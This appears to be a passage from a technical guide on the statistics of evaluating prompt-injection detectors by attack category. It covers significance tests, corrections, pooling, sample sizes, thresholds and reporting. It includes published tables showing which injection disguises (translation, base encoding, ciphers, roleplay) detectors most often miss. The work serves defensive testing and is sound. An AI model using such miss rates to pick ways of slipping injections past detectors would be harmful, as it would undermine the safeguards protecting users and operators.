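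An evaluator can sometimes apply McNemar's test to published totals without seeing the results for each prompt. In *Confidently Wrong*, ProtectAI's detector missed 24 of 30 injections in the misinformation and propaganda category, and Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 missed 3 of 30. The test compares the number of prompts that only one detector missed with the number that only the other missed. If both ran on the same 30 prompts, that split is between 24 to 3, if they missed no prompt in common, and 21 to 0, if ProtectAI's detector also missed all three that Prompt-Guard-2 missed. The exact p-value is below 0.0001 in either case. For totals of 7 and 10 out of 12, the p-value is between 0.25 and 0.45, so the totals alone are enough to show that the lead was inconclusive.

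A better detection rate on roleplay attacks may only mean that the second detector flags more prompts of every kind. Suppose it also flags 9 of the 20 creative requests, including all five that the first detector flagged. The four extra false alarms give a split of 4 to 0 and p = 0.125. Neither comparison is significant, and a lower threshold on the first detector might produce the same pattern. The evaluator should test attacks and harmless prompts separately, with both detectors set to the same overall FPR.

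### Naming the worst category

Some category in a table always has the lowest measured rate, even if the detector is equally good at all of them. An evaluator who warns readers about that category may therefore be warning them about a weakness that doesn't exist.

Suppose a detector has a true detection rate of 90% in each of six categories, and the evaluator tests 12 prompts in each. In any single category, the detector has an 11% chance of catching 9 or fewer prompts (75% or lower). The chance that this happens in at least one of the six categories is 1 − 0.889⁶, or 51%. On average, the lowest of the six observed rates is 78%.

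This can make a useless fix look successful. If the developer retrains the detector on the worst category and retraining changes nothing, the expected result on 12 new prompts is still the true rate, 90%. That would look like an improvement of about 12 points.

*Confidently Wrong* contains a real table of this kind, with 30 injections in each category. Prompt-Guard-2's miss rates in seven categories were:

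| Category | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Language translation | 25 of 30 | 83% |
| Base encoding | 22 of 30 | 73% |
| Substitution ciphers | 22 of 30 | 73% |
| Reverse text | 19 of 30 | 63% |
| Emoji substitution | 16 of 30 | 53% |
| Scams and fraud | 10 of 30 | 33% |
| Misinformation and propaganda | 3 of 30 | 10% |

The spread from 10% to 83% is far too wide to be chance, so the detector performs differently across these categories. But the table does not show that translation is the worst. Translation's miss rate is 10 points above base encoding's, and Newcombe's interval for the difference runs from −11 to 30 points, which includes zero. An evaluator could safely report that the detector misses most disguised injections, but should not rank the disguises.

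### Bonferroni and Holm corrections

The same problem affects significance tests. If an evaluator runs many tests at the 5% level on two equally good detectors, some may come out significant by chance. *Semalith v1.4* (2026), a paper by the developers of a safety classifier, reports McNemar tests comparing an earlier version of that classifier with Prompt-Guard-2 on 16 benchmarks. Sixteen independent tests of equally good detectors would have up to a 56% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁶) of at least one false positive.

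The developers expect the conclusions to hold for version 1.4 because its scores differ from those of version 1.3 by at most 1.3 points on the five benchmarks they compared. That is plausible for large gaps but less so for small ones, because two versions with similar scores can make errors on different prompts, and the test depends on those prompts.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With six tests, a result is significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/6, or about 0.0083. This keeps the chance of at least one false positive across all six at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

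Holm's correction gives the same protection and never accepts fewer results:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests.
3. If it passes, compare the next with 0.05/(m − 1), then 0.05/(m − 2), and so on.
4. Stop at the first failure, and treat that result and all later ones as not significant.

Suppose four tests give p-values of 0.005, 0.015, 0.2 and 0.6. Only the first is significant under Bonferroni, because the limit is 0.0125 for every test. The second is also significant under Holm, where its limit is 0.0167.

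Fisher's exact test can compare each of the six pairs of attack categories in the running example. It takes the total number of misses in the two categories as given and calculates how often chance alone would divide them at least as unevenly as observed.

| Pair | p | Holm limit | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct override and roleplay | 0.0005 | 0.0083 | yes |
| Encoded attack and roleplay | 0.031 | 0.010 | no |
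| Tool injection and roleplay | 0.055 | 0.0125 | no |
| Direct override and encoded attack | 0.16 | 0.0167 | no |
| Direct override and tool injection | 1 | 0.025 | no |
| Encoded attack and tool injection | 1 | 0.05 | no |

Without the correction, the evaluator would have reported two differences instead of only the gap between direct overrides and roleplay. Fisher's test is conservative with small samples, as Bowyer and colleagues point out, which is why it gives a p-value of 0.055 for tool injection and roleplay although Newcombe's interval for that pair excludes zero. Evaluators should not base a decision on a result this close to the significance threshold.

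The evaluator could instead compare each category with all the other attacks combined, which takes four tests. For roleplay, p is 0.0008, or 0.003 after multiplying by four. The weakness on roleplay is therefore not just the result of picking the lowest of four rates.

Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces a test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference. Suppose a second detector catches everything the first one does, and also has a 50% chance of catching each of 12 attacks that the first misses. A single exact McNemar test needs at least six of these extra catches to reach significance, which happens 61% of the time. If the evaluator tests six categories and applies a Bonferroni correction, the test needs at least eight, which happens only 19% of the time. In large samples the loss of power is smaller, and roughly 50% more prompts make up for it.

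The number of tests to correct for depends on which questions the evaluator groups together. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* compares three prompt wordings on two test sets and applies Holm's correction within each set. If an evaluator names one comparison, such as roleplay against everything else, before seeing any results, that comparison needs no correction.

None of this corrects the estimated rates. A significance test may show that roleplay is weaker, but the measured rate for the worst category still tends to be too low, because a category is more likely to rank last when chance has lowered its measured rate.

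### Partial pooling

One way to reduce that bias is to let the other categories influence the estimate. Complete pooling uses the overall rate of 91.7% for every category, while no pooling uses each category's own rate. Partial pooling takes a weighted average of the two, with more weight on a category's own rate when that category has more prompts.

The simplest version uses a Beta prior. A Beta(11, 1) prior has a mean of 11/12, the same as the detector's overall rate, and carries as much weight as 12 prompts. After 7 detections and 5 misses on roleplay, the updated distribution is Beta(18, 6). Its mean is 18/24, or 75%, halfway between the observed roleplay rate of 58.3% and the overall rate of 91.7%, and its 95% interval is 56–90%.

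| Category | Measured rate | Estimate with Beta(11, 1) | Weight on the category's own results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct overrides | 97.1% | 96.3% | 85% |
| Encoded attacks | 90.0% | 90.5% | 71% |
| Roleplay attacks | 58.3% | 75.0% | 50% |
| Tool injections | 100% | 95.0% | 40% |

This prior uses the roleplay results twice, since they are also part of the overall rate. Basing the prior's average on the other three categories (95.4%) would raise the roleplay estimate to 77%.

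The prior's weight of 12 prompts was an arbitrary choice. A hierarchical model estimates it from how much the categories vary. It assumes that

- each category's true rate θ_c comes from Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)), where θ is the average rate across categories and d is the prior's weight in prompts
- the number of detections in a category of n_c prompts, k_c, follows the binomial distribution with rate θ_c

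For given values of θ and d, the estimate for a category is (dθ + k_c)/(d + n_c). If the categories vary only as much as chance would predict, the estimated d is large and the category estimates are close together. If they differ widely, d is small and each estimate stays close to the category's observed rate. Bowyer and colleagues use this model to estimate the average rate θ for questions grouped by task, but it also gives an estimate for each group.

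Four categories provide little information about d. The results in the running example fit best when d is about 7 prompts, which puts the roleplay rate at 69%. However, values of 1.5 and 40 fit at least a third as well and give rates of 61% and 83%, so the choice of prior on d matters. Bowyer and colleagues' prior has an average of one prompt and would leave the roleplay rate close to its measured value.

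The main argument for partial pooling is that it reduces false warnings about tiny categories. In the example with six categories and a true rate of 90% in each, if the evaluator uses a prior centered on 90% with the weight of 12 prompts, the chance that at least one estimate is 75% or lower falls from 51% to under 3%.

The model can hide a real weakness because it treats the categories as interchangeable before the test, and so treats part of any surprising result as luck. But the evaluator has reason to expect a different detection rate on roleplay, because roleplay attacks resemble creative requests and encoded attacks do not. If the detector's true rate on roleplay were 58.3%, the Beta(11, 1) prior would raise the estimate to 75% on average. The 95% interval would lie entirely above the true rate whenever the detector flagged 8 or more of the 12 attacks, which happens in 39% of samples.

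Real detectors differ in how much their miss rates vary across categories. Shire and Kim's detectors caught nearly all the attacks in every category, so pooling would do little harm. Prompt-Guard-2's miss rates in *Confidently Wrong* vary so widely that a rough calculation gives a d of about 3 prompts. A strong prior would badly distort the estimate for a small category in that table.

### Testing the prior

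An evaluator can check whether the observed result is plausible under the prior. If the true roleplay rate came from Beta(11, 1), the detector would flag 7 or fewer of 12 attacks in only 2.4% of tests. This suggests that roleplay doesn't belong with the other categories, or at least that giving the prior the weight of 12 prompts is too much. The evidence is weaker if the evaluator checked all four categories and reported only the most surprising result, since the chance of at least one result this surprising could be nearly 10%.

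A second check, as for a single rate, is to repeat the calculation with a uniform prior, which gives a roleplay estimate of 57%, compared with 75% under Beta(11, 1). Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors throughout. They accept that an informative prior can give narrower intervals, but warn that the knowledge needed to justify one is often missing or unreliable.

The most direct check is to collect new roleplay attacks and see which estimate is closer to the new detection rate. If the detector flags 35 of 60 new attacks, the original measured rate of 58% was right and the pooled estimate was too high. If evaluators have only the original 12 prompts, they should report both the measured and pooled rates so readers can see how far the prior moved the estimate.

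### Tests with few training runs

Some tests cannot give a significant result however large the effect is. Shire and Kim compared false-positive rates in five pairs of training runs, with and without their extra harmless prompts. One of their tests was the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which works as follows:

1. Calculate the difference in each of the five pairs.
2. Rank the differences by size, ignoring whether they are positive or negative.
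3. Add up the ranks of the positive differences and of the negative ones, and take the smaller sum.
4. Calculate how often a sum this small would occur if each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative.

Five differences have 2⁵, or 32, possible patterns of signs. The two most extreme are all positive and all negative, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. McNemar's test with five disagreements has the same minimum for the same reason.

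| Detector and hard-benign prompts | FPR before | FPR after | Paired t-test | Wilcoxon test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, written for the benchmark | 48.1% | 0.1% | 0.0002 | 0.0625 |
| DistilBERT, written for the benchmark | 48.4% | 1.2% | 0.0003 | 0.0625 |
| DeBERTa, public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| DistilBERT, public collections | 46.1% | 39.0% | 0.13 | 0.125 |

Under the Wilcoxon test, a fall from 48.1% to 0.1% would not be significant at the usual 5% level. Shire and Kim recognize that the p-value of 0.0625 reflects the number of runs, not a weak effect. The paired t-test can give a much lower p-value because it also uses the size of the differences, but it assumes that they follow a normal distribution, and five values are too few to confirm that. The assumption makes little difference for an effect this large and consistent.

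Shire and Kim treat their bootstrap as the main evidence for these large effects, but resampling prompts doesn't remove the limit on what five runs can show about the training method. The Wilcoxon p-value of 0.125 for DistilBERT on the public prompts is more informative than it looks. With five pairs and no ties, this value occurs only if the smallest difference has the opposite sign from the other four. The false-positive rate therefore fell in four pairs and rose slightly in one.

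A sixth pair of runs would have lowered the smallest possible p-value to 2/64, or 0.031. Shire and Kim made six comparisons, testing both detectors on each group of prompts and on the whole hard-benign set. With a Bonferroni correction, the Wilcoxon test would need at least eight pairs for any result to be significant.

Small categories have similar limits. If a detector flags all three prompts in one category and none of the three in another, Fisher's test gives p = 0.1. If it detects one of the single-record attack types in the CASCADE audit and misses another, the test gives p = 1. Before running a test, an evaluator should calculate the smallest p-value it could produce, and skip the test if that value would not be significant.

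## Planning and reporting a per-category evaluation

The evaluator in the running example had 12 roleplay attacks and 8 tool injections because those were available, and no later calculation can make up for such small samples. Getting a usable rate for each category requires deciding what to measure and how precisely before collecting prompts. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on a draft guide until March 31, 2026, says consistent evaluation practices are only beginning to emerge. The draft divides evaluation into three stages, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026): set the objectives and choose benchmarks, run the tests, then analyze and report the results.

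### The question and the categories

The evaluator should decide specifically what to learn about each category, because the number of prompts needed depends on the question. For roleplay prompts, the evaluator might want to estimate the detection rate to within ten percentage points, find out whether it is lower than the rate for direct overrides, or show that it is at least 95%. The evaluator should also write down the definition of each category, the rule for prompts that fit several, and the one or two comparisons that matter most, since every extra comparison requires a stricter test.

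Leaving out a category can change the results as much as changing the detector. *Confidently Wrong* dropped several kinds of injection in BIPIA, such as instructions to recommend a book, because a detector is arguably right to let them through. *Passing the Test You Trained On* kept BIPIA's injections that ask for an unrelated, harmless task and found them the hardest group to detect. One detector, trained on BIPIA texts, caught 93% of them, but no other caught more than 39%. These still count as prompt injections by definition. An evaluator can defend keeping or dropping them, but should base that choice on the definition of prompt injection and make it before seeing any scores.

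The test set should then stay fixed. Shire and Kim published checksums (short codes calculated from a file's contents) for their data, so other researchers can confirm they are using the same prompts.

### The threshold

The evaluator sets the threshold next, using harmless prompts that will not appear in the results. *Confidently Wrong* set each detector's threshold to flag about 1% of 399 harmless prompts typed directly to a model and kept it for every other test, but the false-positive rate did not stay at 1%.

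| Detector | Prompts used to set the threshold | Harmless BIPIA documents | NotInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI's detector | 1.0% | 39.7% | 46.0% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, larger version | 1.0% | 14.5% | 19.2% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, smaller version | 1.0% | 2.7% | 13.0% |

Even a threshold set on separate data carries over only to similar text. The prompts used to set it should therefore resemble the application's harmless traffic, and the evaluator should report the FPR measured on the test prompts, not the target FPR.

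About 1,000 harmless prompts are a reasonable minimum for a 1% false-positive target. At that rate, ten of them score above the threshold, which gives a Wilson interval of roughly 0.5–1.8%. With 399 prompts, only four score above it. The threshold should also be the same for every attack category, because a prompt's category is unknown in live traffic.

### How many prompts to collect

To estimate a rate p to within a margin w on either side, the evaluator needs about

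n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / w²

independent prompts. For an expected detection rate of 85% and a margin of ten points, this is 3.84 × 0.1275 / 0.01, or 49. A margin of five points takes 196, because halving the margin quadruples the number. The formula comes from the Wald interval, which is adequate for planning, but the evaluator should still report a Wilson interval. If the detector flags 42 of 49 prompts, that interval is 73–93%. With 12 prompts, the margin at 85% would be about 20 points.

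The expected detection rate is a guess, and a rate closer to 50% requires more prompts. If the detector might catch only 60% of roleplay attacks, a ten-point margin of error requires 93 prompts. An evaluator who can't estimate the rate can plan for 50%, which requires 97.

Comparing two categories takes more data than estimating one. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between rates p₁ and p₂, each category needs about

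n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

prompts. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Separating 90% from 80% takes 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 200 in each category.

An evaluator may instead want to claim, with 95% confidence, that the detector catches at least 95% of a category. Testing 59 prompts with no misses is enough to support this claim. By the calculation behind the rule of three, a detector that catches exactly 95% of the category has a 0.95ⁿ chance of catching all n prompts, which first falls below 5% at n = 59.

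But a good detector can fail this test. If its true detection rate is 99%, it flags all 59 prompts only 55% of the time. A plan that allows one miss needs 93 prompts, and the same detector passes it 76% of the time. The evaluator has to choose between the plans before testing, because starting with 59 prompts and adding 34 after a miss gives a weak detector two chances to pass.

These figures assume independent prompts. If the evaluator writes four wordings of each template and the correlation between wordings of the same template is 0.5, the design effect is 2.5, and the figures rise accordingly.

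| Goal | Independent prompts | Four wordings per template, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 85%, plus or minus 10 points | 49 | 124 prompts from 31 templates |
| 85%, plus or minus 5 points | 196 | 492 prompts from 123 templates |
| Separate 90% from 80% | about 200 per category | 500 prompts from 125 templates per category |
| At least 95%, with no misses | 59 | 148 prompts from 37 templates |

In the first row, writing variants reduces the number of templates needed from 49 to 31, but the evaluator has to run two and a half times as many prompts. More variants cannot reduce the number of templates much further, because at this correlation a ten-point margin needs at least 25 templates, however many variants each one has. The last row is the least reliable, because the evaluator cannot estimate how misses cluster when the detector misses nothing. The safe choice in that case is 59 unrelated templates.

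The evaluator needs a value of ρ for this calculation. A pilot run only to estimate ρ may take more model calls than it saves. On one math benchmark, Qiu's pilot took 2,560 model calls, while a full evaluation of 100 problems took 1,600. Using earlier results takes fewer new calls. On SWE-bench, published results from three earlier systems predicted how much the score's spread would grow with fewer repositories, with a median error of 1%. If evaluators published a detector's verdict on each prompt, later evaluators could use those verdicts in the same way.

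### Oversampling rare categories

If roleplay makes up 10% of the attacks an application receives, a random sample would need 490 attacks to include 49 roleplay attacks. Rarer groups require larger samples. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) reports that only 0.337% of second-phase submissions succeeded completely in the email attack contest described by Abdelnabi and colleagues. A random sample would need about 14,500 submissions to include 49 complete successes.

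The solution is to collect a fixed number of attacks from each category, then weight each category's result by its real share of attacks when calculating the overall rate. The next table compares two ways to divide 196 attacks among the categories. The comparison assumes that the detector's true detection rates are 97% on direct overrides, 90% on encoded attacks, 58% on roleplay and 95% on tool injections, and that real attacks have the same mix as the running example.

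| | In proportion to real attacks | 49 per category |
|---|---|---|
| Roleplay attacks collected | about 20 | 49 |
| Tool injections collected | about 13 | 49 |
| Expected overall rate, weighted back | 91% | 91% |
| Standard error of the overall rate | 1.8 points | 1.9 points |

Testing equal numbers of attacks from each category barely reduces the precision of the overall rate here, and it gives usable results for both small categories. But the evaluator must weight the category rates by their real proportions, because the plain average over the 196 attacks would be 85%, six points too low. If those proportions are unknown, the evaluator should report the category rates and state which weights any overall figure uses.

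Fixing the number of examples in each category in advance also removes a source of random variation. In Qiu's samples from a set of 500 math problems, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 58% of the time when the mix of subjects and difficulty levels varied from sample to sample, compared with 99% when the mix was fixed.

### Matching each attack with harmless prompts

The false-positive rate reported beside a category's detection rate should come from harmless prompts of the same form, because false-positive rates can differ widely between forms. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ProtectAI's detector flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of harmless tool outputs from one simulated agent environment and 66.9% from another.

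For roleplay, the evaluator can write a harmless creative request to match each attack in length, layout and kind of persona. Suppose an evaluator tests 50 such pairs.

| | Harmless request flagged | Harmless request passed |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack flagged** | 18 | 22 |
| **Attack missed** | 2 | 8 |

The detection rate is 40 of 50 (80%) and the matching FPR is 20 of 50 (40%). These two rates don't show that the detector handled both prompts correctly in only 22 pairs. In another 18 it flagged both, so it may have reacted to the persona rather than the attack. A detector that reacted only to the persona would get no pairs right.

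The matching must not create a new clue. If every attack contains a clause about breaking rules and no harmless request does, a detector can succeed by looking for that clause, so some harmless requests should have characters who break rules within the story. The evaluator should also include creative requests from real users, because good results on prompts written for a test may not carry over to other prompts, as happened with Shire and Kim's retrained detectors.

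Tool outputs are easier to match, because a program can produce both the clean and the injected versions. *Passing the Test You Trained On* replayed the correct sequence of tool calls for each task in a simulated environment and recorded the clean outputs. It then planted attacks in the environment's data, repeated the calls and labeled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. Searching for the attack text would have missed some cases, since the environment rearranges the line breaks in longer passages.

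Reporting both rates for each group also separates failures that a single score would combine. When Shire and Kim tested detectors on text from specialized fields, DistilBERT's detection rate on code fell to 43.5%. On legal text, the logistic regression's detection rate did not change, but it flagged 25.2% of harmless prompts.

### Verdicts that refer a text to a person

The rates so far apply to detectors that either flag a prompt or pass it. CASCADE can also refer a text to a person. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş ran CASCADE's full pipeline with and without a language model that reviews some of the referrals.

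| | Allowed | Referred | Denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks, without model review | 182 | 3,269 | 28 |
| Harmless texts, without model review | 1,343 | 155 | 23 |
| Attacks, with model review | 182 | 1,826 | 1,471 |
| Harmless texts, with model review | 1,343 | 106 | 72 |

Without model review, the FPR is 178 of 1,521 (11.70%) if referrals count as flags and 23 of 1,521 (1.51%) if only denials do. The corresponding detection rates, given earlier, are 94.8% and 0.8%. Reporting the 1.51% FPR alongside the 94.8% detection rate would misrepresent the detector, because the two rates use different definitions of a flag.

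Even the 1.51% is weak evidence of how well CASCADE recognizes attacks, because all 23 false denials came from a component designed to check a model's output. The pipeline had run this component on the first 100 characters of each input, where it blocked, for example, a question about resetting a forgotten password.

Counting referrals as flags hides how many texts people must review. Counted this way, the two versions of the pipeline have identical error rates, but one refers 68.5% of all texts to a person and the other 38.6%. These shares also depend on the proportion of attacks, which is 70% in the test set. If attacks made up 1% of traffic and the error rates stayed the same, the version without model review would refer about 11% of texts.

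How to count a referral depends on what the application does with the referred text. If the application holds the text until someone has read it, the referral interrupts a legitimate user and counts toward the FPR, but it stops an attack only if the reviewer recognizes it. If the application forwards the text and reviews it later, the referral should count as a pass. The evaluator should publish the number of passes, referrals and denials for every category. If four of the five creative requests flagged in the running example were referrals and one was a denial, the FPR would be 25% with referrals counted as flags and 5% with them counted as passes.

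### Categories that stay small

An evaluator who cannot find enough attacks of one kind has to decide whether to report the rate. When a detector misses fewer than ten attacks, *Confidently Wrong* omits the detector's average confidence on those misses but still reports the miss rate. For example, Prompt-Guard-2 missed 4 of 396 jailbreaks, so the table gives a miss rate of 1.0% with an interval of 0.3–2.0%, but no average confidence.

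That rule makes sense for an average over the misses, which would be based on four prompts, but it would be a poor rule for detection rates. All four categories in the running example have fewer than ten misses, so the rule would remove even the result for direct overrides, which is based on 70 prompts.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş label types with fewer than 20 records "descriptive only", but their table still reports 100.00% for a type with a single record and gives no interval. If someone copies that figure without the label, readers won't see the warning.

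Health agencies have stricter rules. *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017) withholds a proportion if the sample size or effective sample size is below 30, or if the Clopper-Pearson interval is at least 30 points wide. An interval between 5 and 30 points wide must also be no wider than 130% of the proportion. Results of 0% or 100% that meet the other criteria go to a reviewer. Washington State Department of Health's *DOH Data Presentation for the Public* withholds or combines results with a numerator from 1 to 9, but shows a zero with an upper limit of 3/n. Oregon Health Authority's *Small Numbers Reporting Guidelines* (2024) encourages merging groups rather than withholding results where possible.

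The table applies these rules to the running example, treating the prompts as independent. For Washington's rule, the numerator is the number of misses.

| Rule | Direct overrides (68 of 70) | Encoded attacks (27 of 30) | Roleplay (7 of 12) | Tool injections (8 of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold below ten misses | withheld | withheld | withheld | withheld |
| Washington State Department of Health | withheld | withheld | withheld | 0% missed, limit 37.5% |
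| "Descriptive only" below 20 records | 97.1% | 90.0% | 58.3%, descriptive | 100%, descriptive |
| Parker and colleagues | 97.1% | 90.0% | withheld | withheld |
| Merge the two smallest | 97.1% | 90.0% | 75.0% (15 of 20) | merged with roleplay |
| Counts with Wilson intervals | 90–99% | 74–97% | 32–81% | 68–100% |

Washington's rule would publish only the category with the fewest prompts. Parker and colleagues' rule gives a more sensible result, but it depends on which rate the evaluator prints. The 90% detection rate for encoded attacks passes, but the equivalent 10% miss rate fails because its interval is 24 points wide, more than twice the rate itself. The standard would require a footnote saying that the miss rate may be unreliable, which matters because a security team cares about the miss rate.

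Their rule for perfect scores is also too lenient for prompts written from templates. The usual formula for effective sample size doesn't work at 0% or 100%, so they use the actual sample size for those scores. Forty wordings of one attack, all flagged, would therefore meet the minimum of 30.

Withholding a rate hides the detector's poor results on the few prompts available, and readers may assume that the category was never tested. Merging categories hides the differences between them. The 75% for roleplay and tool injections combined describes neither, and it would be different if the evaluator had collected more of one kind. Merging works when the labels mean the same thing, as in CASCADE's data, which spells "indirect prompt injection" in two ways, with five records under one spelling and one under the other.

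Reporting counts with their intervals, even wide ones, withholds the least information, though readers may remember a rate of 58% and forget its interval of 32–81%. Parker and colleagues wrote their standard for large reports that have no room for intervals and no one to examine each figure. A table with four attack categories has room for intervals, and someone can check every figure in it. The evaluator should therefore include the counts and intervals in the table, but leave rates for very small categories out of headlines and rankings.

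### The CASCADE checklist

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş turned the problems they found in their own evaluation into a ten-item checklist. Most of the items also affect category results.

| What to report | Use for category results |
|---|---|
| 1. How each verdict counts, and how often each occurred | Give all verdict counts for each category |
| 2. The share of texts referred, and the precision of denials | The referral share can differ between categories |
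| 3. Where the texts came from, with results for each source | A whole category may come from one source |
| 4. A baseline that reads only the wrapper or template | It can show that a category is easy for the wrong reason |
| 5. The original of each derived text, with paired results | It gives the number of families in a category |
| 6. Duplicates and overlap with reference data, with results after removing them | Removing them may leave few prompts in a small category |
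| 7. Evidence that compared versions share the same components | No direct use |
| 8. Whether earlier inputs affect later verdicts | Order effects can look like category differences |
| 9. The verdict, score and threshold for each text | Other researchers can regroup the prompts |
| 10. How and on what data the developers chose the threshold | It affects every category |

Items 1, 3, 5 and 9 are the most useful for per-category results, but item 8 is easy to overlook. CASCADE's thresholds changed after a warm-up period, and its rule for denying high-scoring texts took effect only among the first 48 of 5,000 records. If an evaluator had sorted the records by category, the first category would have seemed to receive harsher verdicts. Shuffling the prompts prevents this.

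The checklist does not include the number of prompts in each category or an interval for each rate. A per-category evaluation needs both.

### Reporting the running example

Suppose the 120 attacks in the running example came from 50 families, with equal numbers of prompts per family within each category, and each harmless prompt came from a separate source. The second interval in the table uses the effective sample size, assuming a correlation of 0.5 within families.

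| Category | Flagged | Families | Detection rate | 95% Wilson interval | Interval allowing for families | FPR on matching harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct overrides | 68 of 70 | 35 | 97.1% | 90–99% | 88–99% | not measured |
| Encoded attacks | 27 of 30 | 10 | 90.0% | 74–97% | 66–98% | not measured |
| Roleplay attacks | 7 of 12 | 3 | 58.3% | 32–81% | 22–88% | 5 of 20, 25.0% (11–47%) |
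| Tool injections | 8 of 8 | 2 | 100% | 68–100% | 45–100% | not measured |
| **All attacks** | **110 of 120** | **50** | **91.7%** | **85–95%** | **83–96%** | **12 of 480, 2.5% (1.4–4.3%), all harmless prompts** |

A misleading summary could use only correct figures:

> The detector catches 91.7% of prompt injections with 90.2% precision. It catches every tool injection. Its main weakness is roleplay, where it catches only 58.3% of attacks.

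The precision applies only when one prompt in five is an attack. "Every tool injection" refers to eight prompts from two templates, and 12 prompts are too few to justify the decimal in 58.3%. The summary also omits the false alarms on creative requests, so a developer who reads it might lower the threshold and block even more harmless stories.

A correct summary is longer:

> At a threshold fixed before the test, the detector flagged 110 of 120 attacks and 12 of 480 harmless prompts. More than half of the attacks were direct overrides, and the overall detection rate would differ with another mix of attacks. The detector flagged 7 of 12 roleplay attacks and 5 of 20 harmless creative requests. It is probably weaker on roleplay than on direct overrides, but the roleplay attacks came from only three templates, and its true detection rate on roleplay could be anywhere from about 22% to 88%. It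 flagged all eight tool injections, but eight attacks from two templates are too few to rule out a high miss rate. The test included no harmless tool outputs, so it could not measure false positives on them.
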